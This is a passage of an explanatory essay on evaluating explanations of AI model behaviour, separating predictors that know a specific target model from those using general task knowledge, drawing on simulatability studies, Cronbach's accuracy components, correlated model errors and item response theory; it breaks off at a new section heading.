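# Telling explainers that model a target AI system from explainers that model the task

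## What is the difference between predicting a model and predicting a task?

People who build or use AI systems often want to know why a system behaves as it does. A doctor may ask which facts about a patient led a model to flag possible heart disease, and a programmer may ask why a chatbot made a mistake about a piece of code. The explanation can come from a researcher who studies the model, another AI model, a software tool that turns the model's internal activity into words, or the chatbot itself when a user asks for its reasons. The source of the explanation is the *explainer*, and the model being explained is the *target*.

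Explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to check because the true causes of that behaviour are usually unknown, as *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out. Many earlier studies judged explanations by how they looked, either by asking people to rate them or by counting the phrases that a model's explanation shared with a human's. Both methods can mislead. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the correct answer is A and the target model answers B. An explanation that argues for A will score higher because it resembles the human explanation more closely than one that argues for B, but it cannot be the reason the target answered B. In the experiments reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), how highly people rated an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

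Prediction gives researchers something firmer to measure, because a good explanation should make its reader better at guessing what the target will do next. That reader, human or machine, is the *predictor* (many papers say "simulator"). *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that fails this test. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is sensible as a remark about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 answered no to that question.

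The two main forms of prediction test both go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output", so if the model gets a question wrong, the person should predict that wrong answer. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person had to work out what to change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal instead edited the inputs and asked people to predict the new outputs, which is easier to do at scale, and most later work has followed them. *Counterfactual simulatability* now means how well an explanation given for one input lets an observer predict the model's output on an edited or related input.

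In one case that Karvonen and colleagues collected, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names had misled the model. If so, neutral names should remove the error. When the experimenters renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on such predictions. It compares a predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, then divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible.

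### Where a correct prediction comes from

A predictor can be right about a target for reasons that have little to do with that target. For example, anyone who knows about penguins will guess that an unnamed chatbot will answer "no" to "Can penguins fly?", and will nearly always be right. That guess relies on *task knowledge*, which is whatever helps to predict the target but holds for models in general, such as right answers, the difficulty of questions and common errors. *Target-specific information* is whatever helps to predict this target and does not help equally with other models. A high prediction score can come from either, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. Hase and colleagues described a version of this confound in 2020, warning that a predictor's success does not reflect the quality of an explanation if the predictor could have guessed the behaviour from the input alone.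 They also warned of *label leakage*, where an explanation gives away the answer to be predicted, so the score rises without any insight into the target.

It helps to split predictive success into three parts.

- **What the question gives away.** This covers the right answer and also the tempting wrong one. A trick question that fools most models belongs here, since a predictor can foresee the mistake without knowing which model it is dealing with.
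- **The target's overall habits.** A target may prefer the first option, or say "yes" too often. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give the example of a model that completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time. A predictor that says "even" every time scores 80% without reading a single sequence.
- **How this target differs from others on this question.** Here the predictor needs to know something about the target and the question together, for instance that this model, unlike most, goes wrong on leap years.

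Habits are hard to place in either of the other two categories. A preference for the first option is task knowledge if every model has it, and target-specific information if only one target does. Even target-specific information of this kind is very limited, because one fact covers a thousand questions, and an explainer that has learned only that fact has not explained much about its target.

### Two targets and three predictors

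Suppose two targets, A and B, answer the same 1,000 two-option questions. Each gets 850 right and 150 wrong. Both get the same 60 questions wrong, and each gets another 90 wrong that the other gets right. Since there are only two options, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

The *answer-key predictor* always predicts the right answer. It matches each target 850 times and scores 85% on both.

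The *common-error predictor* does the same, but also predicts the 60 errors that A and B share. It scores 91% (910 out of 1,000) on both.

The *A-specialist* also starts from the answer key. It misses the shared errors but predicts 50 of the 90 errors that only A makes. On A it scores 850 + 50 = 900, or 90%. Those 50 predictions are all wrong for B, which answers those questions correctly, so on B it scores 850 − 50 = 800, or 80%.

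| Predictor | Score on A | Score on B | Score on A, only where A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-key predictor | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Common-error predictor | 91% | 91% | 50% |
| A-specialist | 90% | 80% | 78% |

The common-error predictor has the highest raw accuracy on A, but it would make exactly the same predictions about B. Of the three, only the A-specialist captures anything particular to A. The last column shows this using the 180 questions on which A and B give different answers, 90 that only A gets wrong and 90 that only B gets wrong. On these, the answer key and the common-error predictor do no better than a coin toss, while the A-specialist predicts A's answer correctly on 140.

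Weak knowledge of a target can lower a predictor's accuracy. If A errs on 15% of 1,000 questions, a predictor that always gives the right answer matches A 85% of the time. Now suppose the predictor can also pick out 100 questions on which A errs 40% of the time, although other models find them no harder than the rest. This is real knowledge of A, but if the predictor bets on an error for all 100, it gains 40 questions and loses 60, and its accuracy falls to 83%. It would score better by ignoring what it knows about A and always giving the right answer. A score based on probabilities instead of single guesses would give it some credit for that knowledge.

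The example also depends on the choice of B. If we add a target C, a lightly retrained copy of A that also gets 850 questions right and repeats the 50 errors the A-specialist predicts, the A-specialist scores 90% on both A and C. Comparing those two scores would suggest that it has no information specific to A. Information is specific to a target only relative to some set of other models, and specificity is harder to show when those models closely resemble the target.

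Experiments have found predictors much like the common-error predictor. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that text classifiers would assign. In one condition, the predictors received a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no information about the classifier. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5 on average. The predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every label the classifier got right. Since the predictors had no information about the classifier, they must have matched its errors for some other reason. Perhaps the same texts mislead both models, or perhaps some of the official labels are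 doubtful.

Explanations made little difference in these tests. One classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method gave words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" as evidence for the label "dentist", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Predictors averaged 0.712 with either method. On easy material like this, raw scores mostly reflect what predictors already know about dentists.

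### Knowing people and knowing a person

Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1950s. To measure empathy, they had a judge fill in a personality questionnaire as the judge thought another person would, and counted agreement with that person's real answers as insight into that person. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, took these scores apart with algebra. (The technical report became a journal article in 1955, the version that later writers usually cite.) The starting point is that anyone's answer to any item splits into four terms:

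answer = overall average + this person's general level + this item's general level + remainder

The general levels are deviations from the overall average, and the remainder is whatever they don't account for. Suppose models choose the first option on 50% of questions on average and target A does so on 58%, so A's general level is +8 points. On one question, 90% of models choose the first option, so that question's level is +40. These facts alone would predict that A chooses the first option there with 98% probability. If A chooses the second option, the remainder is −98 points, and only someone who knows how A responds to this question in particular could have predicted it.

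A judge's predictions split in the same way. Comparing them with the real answers term by term gives four separate errors, which add up to the average squared error. Cronbach called the four components Elevation, Differential Elevation, Stereotype Accuracy and Differential Accuracy. Elevation measures whether the judge uses the same part of the answer scale as people do on average. Differential Elevation measures how well the judge predicts who tends to give high answers across all items, and corresponds to a target's overall habits. Stereotype Accuracy is skill at predicting how people in general answer each item, or "predicting the generalized other", and corresponds to what can be predicted from the question alone. Differential Accuracy is skill at predicting how people differ on a given item. It most resembles insight into a person, and it is the component where the A-specialist has an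 advantage.

Cronbach tried the method on eight candidates for interviewing jobs at Cornell University, who had interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. The correlation between predicted and actual item averages was high, about 0.71 for the average judge, while the correlations for telling individuals apart were positive but mostly low. The candidate who was best at telling people apart on particular items ranked second to last on Stereotype Accuracy. Eight people are too few to prove much, and Cronbach offered the figures only as an illustration, but they show how one total score can hide two abilities that need not go together.

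Someone who only wants to know what an AI model will do next should use general knowledge of the task freely. Cronbach cites evidence that judges predict a stranger better when they describe a typical member of the stranger's group than when they try to describe the individual. Cronbach also warns that drawing distinctions on thin evidence adds error, much as the bets on A's errors did above. But it is a mistake for a researcher to credit an explanation for a score that came from task knowledge.

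Cronbach's one firm recommendation was to measure the components separately. The controls that AI researchers have proposed are ways of doing so.

- A *task-only baseline* is the score of a predictor that sees the question but not the explanation or the target's internals, and an explainer earns credit only for what it adds.
- Careful choice of test questions makes task knowledge less useful, for instance by including as many of the target's errors as its correct answers, or by keeping only *disagreement items*, questions on which two targets behave differently.
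- In a *target swap*, experimenters score the same explainer against the behaviour of a different or altered target, where target-specific information should stop helping.
- In an *explainer swap*, also called cross-prediction, they keep the target and the training data fixed and compare different models as explainers.
- A test on a *held-out model*, a target whose behaviour played no part in training the explainer, shows whether a skill learned on some models carries over to a new one.

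### Carrying information and having special access

Studies often don't separate whether an explainer carries information specific to its target from whether the target has *privileged access* to itself. A target has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

An explainer can have a lot of information about A in particular even if A cannot describe itself. The A-specialist, for example, could be an engineer with a spreadsheet of A's past mistakes. Conversely, a model might have special access to its own workings and still recite the textbook explanation when a user asks for its reasons.

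Swapping the explainer gives evidence about whether a model has privileged access to its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that, after training, a model should explain its own inner workings more accurately than a different model given the same training about it. If it does, it may have access that the other model lacks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a rival explanation, that models simply predict similar models better and the target is most similar to itself.

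A tie, such as the one Karvonen and colleagues found, is evidence against a self-advantage in that setting, but it doesn't show whether the two models use information specific to the target. Both may have learned the target's quirks from the data, or both may have learned which prompt edits tend to matter for any model, which is task knowledge.

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, and took this as a sign of privileged access. But they matched the outside models to the target only by their behaviour on the question at hand. An outside model that had studied thousands of the target's answers might have helped predictors just as much. The result is therefore better evidence that self-explanations carry information specific to the target than that only the target could have supplied it.

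Papers also differ in what they compare a model against when they call its access "privileged". Li's group compares it with another model that had the same training. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard, requiring a model's process for learning about itself to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compare against the input, so a report qualifies only if it depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) uses the word in much the same way. These standards can lead to different conclusions. The A-specialist would beat a predictor that has only the input and general knowledge, but would still lack privileged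 access in the sense of Li's group, since anyone could consult the same spreadsheet.

Sometimes the answer to both questions is no, even though the reports sound like self-knowledge. Song and colleagues asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then judge whether their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence, and they answered "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They had a general idea of what high-temperature text looks like, but they were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

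## How much of a model's behaviour can be predicted without knowing the model?

A great deal of a language model's behaviour can be predicted without knowing the model, because language models are similar despite having different makers and sizes. Many of their answers match because they are correct. Models also share many wrong answers, because they learn from overlapping collections of books, web pages and code, and their makers then train them in similar ways. Someone who has studied several models can often guess how a new one will respond before seeing any of its answers.

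The better a target does on a test, the more of its choices an answer key alone will predict. An explainer that models only the task can therefore most easily appear to model the target when the target is strongest.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models will agree with each other most of the time, even if accuracy is all they have in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a correction called *error consistency*, which comes from earlier work comparing image classifiers with people:

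k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for models with accuracies a₁ and a₂. Two models with unrelated errors will agree on 82% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, and on 50% if each is right half the time. So an observed agreement of 82% gives a k of 0 for a pair of models with 90% accuracy, and 0.64 for a pair with 50% accuracy.

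Targets A and B from the earlier example each got 850 of 1,000 questions right. Both were right on 760 questions and both were wrong on 60, so they agreed on 82%. Two models with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on 74.5%. That makes k about 0.29, so A's and B's errors overlap more than they would by chance, but far from completely.

On questions with more than two options, error consistency counts two models as agreeing even when they choose different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues therefore devised a version that compares the probabilities the models assign to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even by this revised measure. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to arise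 just because strong models fail only on the hardest ones.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

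Some of this similarity comes from shared origins. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Even after the researchers allowed for these factors, more accurate models agreed more on their errors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

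Random choice is a weak baseline because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If most models fall for the same wrong option, two models can both choose it without having anything else in common. That matters for studying how models come to resemble each other, but it matters less here, because a predictor that can identify the tempting option will score well whether or not the models are otherwise similar.

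Some questions have no favourite wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. Across the questions, the actual share varied fairly evenly from that level up to 100%. A predictor that knows only how models in general behave could therefore predict the exact wrong answer on some of these questions but would do little better than chance on others.

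Mistakes in the answer key could also make models look alike, because several models that gave the correct answer would all be marked wrong in the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this using rough numerical estimates, with no options to choose from. The errors of 15 small models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the models did tend to overestimate and underestimate the same things.

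Models often choose the same answers even when the questions are about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write four-option questions about made-up concepts, such as a fictional "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one option as correct. Other models then tried to answer the questions. When they gave an answer, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This rose to 86% when the question-writer had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering models never saw that paragraph.

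The researchers tried 340 of these questions themselves and scored 35% and 55% on the two kinds. In the questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. That is part of the explanation, but always choosing the longest option would not have reached 86%. The questions had no factual answer, so the models must have picked up on other regularities in how models write questions. A predictor that is itself a language model may have the same advantage when it predicts a target's output.

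### One difficulty number for every model

Exam designers have long had a way to describe test-takers who struggle with the same questions. In the simplest form of *item response theory*, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. For a stronger model with ability 2, the chances are 95% and 27%. The stronger model does better on both questions, but both models do worse on the harder one.

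So one difficulty number per question helps predict every model. In Cronbach's terms, ability is the person's general level, difficulty is the item's general level, and the rest is chance. If the Rasch model were exactly true, two AI models of equal ability would have the same chance of success on every question, so nothing about a particular target except its ability would help predict where it succeeds.

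*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used this method to rate the questions in six datasets. For one dataset, about 16,000 ability and difficulty ratings summarise some 52 million results from 4,359 models on 12,032 questions. The difficulty ratings also carried over to models not used to produce them, as the accuracy of the Qwen3 models fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. But the ratings correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, so people's judgements of difficulty may be a poor guide to which questions models get wrong.

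More elaborate versions, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out, add up to two more numbers per question. One is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones (a), and the other is the chance of getting it right by guessing (c):

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

Even with these additions, a weaker model never has better odds than a stronger one on any question, but real models follow a common order only loosely. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compared four models and found a correlation of 0.40 to 0.52, depending on the pair, between which questions two models got right. Other models' results can therefore serve as a rough difficulty score, but they leave a lot unexplained.

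### Predicting success from the question alone

Difficulty ratings of this kind require many models to have already answered the question. To predict success on new questions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and on how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 targets, they trained a simple classifier to predict success from those ratings.

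Given one question the target got right and one it got wrong, the classifiers gave the higher chance of success to the one it got right about 84% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 81% on types of task absent from training and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. The classifiers were trained on their own target's past results, so some of their success may reflect that target's strengths and weaknesses, but their only input when making a prediction was ratings of the question.

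Such predictions can fail when the subject changes. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) predicts success from the text of the questions, using several dimensions of ability instead of one. The method ranked questions well by how likely a given model was to answer them correctly when it had been trained on similar material. On a different kind of material, its rankings were often close to chance, even though the reported figures are the 90th percentile across models, not the average. Knowledge of which questions are hard for models seems to be partly knowledge of particular benchmarks.

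Accuracy scores can also hide how little a predictor has learned. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would have done just as well.

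In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested how much a predictor's accuracy depended on knowing which model had answered. They trained one predictor on the records of eight target models, showing it each question and the option the target had chosen. Withholding the target's name reduced accuracy only from 78.9% to 76.3%, probably because a predictor that can judge whether an answer is right has little need to know which model gave it.

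A model's predictions about itself can rest on the same general knowledge. In *LLM Metacognition*, a research post by the company Pareto, 19 models predicted whether they could answer questions before trying them. One shared difficulty scale accounted for 55% of the variation in their predictions, and the models differed mainly in how cautious they were. Their average confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. The test used only one set of factual questions, so the results might differ for other subjects.

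### Using one model to explain another

The agreement discussed so far is in models' answers, but an explanation usually makes a claim about what produced them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when measurements on an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, also hold for a closed one. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much that preference changed.

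The table shows how much of the variation in one model's results another model's results could account for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value is the median across pairs of models.

| Questions compared | Agreement on the answer | Agreement on the effect of deleting a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Right answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
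| Right answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Over all the questions, the models agreed much more about the answers than about which sentences mattered. Most of that gap disappears once the right answer is held fixed. Much of the 0.72 came from models leaning towards "true" when the answer was true and "false" when it was false, which the answer key alone predicts. The last two rows need some care, because keeping only questions that both models got right leaves less variation in their leanings, which by itself tends to lower the correlation.

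The effects of deleting sentences were also partly shared, so an explanation can be correct about a target even if it comes from studying another model. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for looking for overlapping words. On the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47%. When one sentence plainly contains the answer, naming that sentence is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has any information about GPT-4o.

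### Where models differ

However, models with similar total scores can have very different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions. Two of them, both variants of Llama-3-70B, differed by only seven right answers overall, yet one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at a type of logic puzzle. The Rasch model would give these two almost identical odds on every question.

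To capture such differences, Luo and colleagues place models and questions on a shared map. They take the Rasch score (here, the model's ability plus the question's easiness) and subtract the distance between the model and the question. A model does better on questions near it on the map, so two models of equal ability can have different strengths.

Some of the differences came from simple biases toward particular answer options. Two variants of Mistral 7B got almost the same total on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, but one did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such biases from the scores, two models whose totals had differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of ranking places in opposite directions. The biases were stronger when evaluators scored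 the option letters than when they scored the text of the options, so they depend partly on the test format. Models still showed distinct patterns of strength after the analysis accounted for these biases.

These differences are real, but a predictor may be unable to guess them from general knowledge. In a small test from 2026, an independent researcher asked newer models to reproduce the mistakes of older ones on four-option maths questions, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o had got 105 questions wrong. Answering normally, GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong answer on 24 of them. When prompted to consider what errors GPT-4o would make, it matched 52.

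GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could act like a weaker model in general, but they hardly distinguished one weaker model from another. When we changed the name in the prompt from GPT-4o to another older model, GPT-5.4 switched to the newly named model's answer on only 14 of 211 questions where the two older models had given different answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 7 of 209.

GPT-4o's particular errors may still be predictable. GPT-5.4 had only the model's name and whatever it had learned in training, and a predictor that had studied thousands of GPT-4o's answers might do much better. The count of 52 covers only questions that GPT-4o got wrong. If a prompt makes a predictor expect more errors, the predictor will catch more of the real ones, but it may also predict errors on questions the target got right.

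### What a high score means on its own

Correcting for accuracy takes away the credit a predictor gets for knowing the right answers, but it may not solve the problem. We can check by using the formula for k to compare target A's actual answers with the predictions of each of the three predictors from the earlier example.

| Predictor | Raw score on A | Agreement expected by chance | Corrected score (k) |
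|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-key predictor | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Common-error predictor | 91% | 80.8% | 0.53 |
| A-specialist | 90% | 81.5% | 0.46 |

The answer-key predictor's score drops to zero, as it should. But the common-error predictor still beats the A-specialist, even though it would make the same predictions about target B. The correction removes what a predictor gains from the target's accuracy but not what it gains from errors that many models share, which Kim and colleagues found to be common.

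Even after this correction, a high score shows that the predictor can anticipate the target's answers to questions like those in the test. It does not show whether the predictor would do worse on another model.

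## What does a task-only baseline rule out, and how strong must it be?

Comparison with a task-only baseline measures only how much an explanation adds to a predictor's accuracy, so the result depends on the task information the predictor already has. If the baseline is too weak, the explanation gets credit for supplying task information that the predictor lacked.

### Four baselines, from weakest to strongest

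Suppose a target AI system uses short profiles to classify employees as likely or unlikely to leave the company soon. A researcher who wants to know whether the target's explanations help people predict its answers could compare the predictions people make with those explanations to any of four baselines.

- **The target's most common answer.** A rule that always gives this answer takes away credit for the target's overall habits. An explanation can still earn credit for anything that separates one employee from another, including the ordinary observation that badly paid newcomers tend to leave.
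- **A weak model that reads the question.** This takes away credit for the obvious cases. A weak model will miss many of the harder right answers and many of the errors that models share, so an explanation can still score well by supplying them.
- **A strong model that reads the question.** This removes much more task knowledge. The remaining credit can come from information about the target, including its habits, or from whatever task knowledge the strong model still lacks.
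- **A strong model that also sees the target's answer to a related question.** If the target has just said that one employee will leave, it will probably say the same about a very similar employee. This baseline isn't strictly task-only, because even one answer from the target can reveal a habit or hint at where it draws the line.

The baselines are ordered by how much information they use, but their scores may not follow that order. If a target answers "no" for almost every employee, the first rule will predict it better than a strong model that judges each employee on the merits. The first rule takes very little compute, so it is worth reporting alongside the others.

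### Measuring the improvement

*Simulatability gain* is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A predictor that already scores 90% can improve by at most 10 points, while one that scores 60% can improve by 40. *Normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), the measure that Mayne and colleagues introduced, allows for this:

NSG = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

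An NSG of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0% means they made no difference. If the explanations made predictions worse, NSG is negative.

We can apply both formulas to target A from the earlier example, with the answer key's 85% as the baseline.

| Predictor | Accuracy on A | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-error predictor | 91% | 6 points | 40% |
| A-specialist | 90% | 5 points | 33% |

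The common-error predictor again beats the answer-key baseline, so an explainer can do the same using only a list of questions that most models get wrong.

A weaker baseline makes this worse. Suppose the predictor is a small model that matches A on only 70% of the questions, and it learns nothing from the explanations except the right answers. Its accuracy rises to 85%, a gain of 15 points and an NSG of 50%. This beats the A-specialist's result, even though the explanations contain no information specific to A.

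Suppose the baseline predictor correctly predicts the 60 errors that A and B share, so it starts at 91%. A list of those errors then adds nothing. An explanation that conveys the A-specialist's 50 extra errors raises accuracy to 96%, a gain of 5 points and an NSG of 56%. Against the answer key, the same 50 errors gave an NSG of only 33%, because that baseline left more room for improvement. NSG figures from studies with different baselines are therefore hard to compare.

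### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues used NSG to test 18 targets from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They built 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records about people, and the target had to predict things like heart disease, income or whether an employee would leave. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features, such as education and time at the company. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.

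For each pair of questions, the target answered the first and explained its answer. A predictor then saw the first question, the target's answer and the second question, and guessed the target's answer to the second. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. Five models served as predictors, and the main results average over them. The guess without the explanation is the fourth kind of baseline. It gives the predictor more information than the baseline Hase and colleagues used in 2020, where the predictor saw only the input.

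Explanations helped with every target. The gain ranged from 3.8 points for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 10.8 points for Gemma-3-4B, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

The averages combine subjects with very different NSGs, such as 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from some models made predictions less accurate, and Gemma-3-12B's NSG was −30.4%. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that the car should not take active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would also let the car continue if the men and women were swapped, but when the experimenters swapped them, it chose to swerve.

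Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors get the second question wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the target. Some of these may be hard questions, since the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation.

The choice of questions protects these results from one part of the confound. On the six datasets with right answers, the targets' average accuracy ranged from 39% to 67%, so an answer key would have predicted their answers poorly. Even without explanations, the predictors did better than an answer key would have, matching the targets 64% to 75% of the time.

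But the targets may still have shared many judgements, right or wrong. An explanation that names short tenure as the main warning sign could help predict any model that treats short tenure the same way. Explanations borrowed from models in other families gave predictors most of the same benefit. The 11.0% to 36.5% therefore measures how useful the explanations were to these predictors, and only part of it can come from information that the target alone supplied.

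### How much could any explanation achieve?

No predictor can score 100% on a target that gives different answers to the same question. If a target says "yes" to a question seven times out of ten, the best strategy is to predict "yes" every time, which will be wrong three times out of ten.

To find this ceiling, Mayne and colleagues asked two of the targets the second questions many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always gives the target's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal predictor's NSG was 77.8%, compared with a measured 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

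Predictors matched Qwen3-32B 71% of the time without explanations and 81% with them. The ceiling works out to about 94%, so the explanations provided a little under half of the possible improvement, and randomness accounts for only part of the remaining mismatches.

The ideal predictor has complete knowledge of the target's likely answers, which is far more than we could expect an explanation of one answer to convey. Predictors might also close some of the remaining gap without better explanations if they knew more about how models in general answer such questions.

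### Weaker baselines and better predictors

In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues tried a weaker baseline, with the six Qwen 3 models as targets. The baseline predictor saw only the second question, without the target's answer to the first. Explanations still helped with every target, but Qwen3-0.6B went from the smallest gain under the standard baseline to the largest.

This happened because Qwen3-0.6B gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, which a predictor that judged each question on its merits could not have guessed. Seeing one of the model's answers gave the predictor a good clue to the rest. Under the weaker baseline, that improvement counted toward the explanation condition, even though the answer alone would have produced much of it.

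The choice of predictor also matters. The table gives the average results for each of the five predictors, with NSG calculated from the rounded accuracies and gains.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 points | 36% |
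| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 points | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points | 23% |

The two strongest predictors gained less than half as many points as the others. Their NSG was also lower, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. Gemini 3 Flash without an explanation did about as well as Gemma-3-27B with one, so switching to the better model helped about as much as reading the explanation. The comparison is a little rough because the two stronger predictors made only about a sixth as many predictions as the other three.

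Stronger predictors may already have the task knowledge that explanations give to weaker ones, and they may also learn more about the target from its first answer. Either way, some of the explanation's apparent value came from information that a stronger predictor doesn't need. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the five predictors were not the best models available even at the time, and a stronger one might shrink the gain further. It might also get more out of the explanations, so the gain need not fall to zero.

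Some of the difference arises because the weaker predictors greatly overestimated how often the target would change its answer. When the target's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%.

Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of the explanations, and for a practical user it is one. But a predictor could also avoid the mistake by relying on the fact that models in general often give the same answer after small changes to a question. A rule that always predicts an unchanged answer would never make this mistake, although it would miss every real change. Its score would be a useful fifth baseline for any study that tests related pairs of questions.

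### When the target changes

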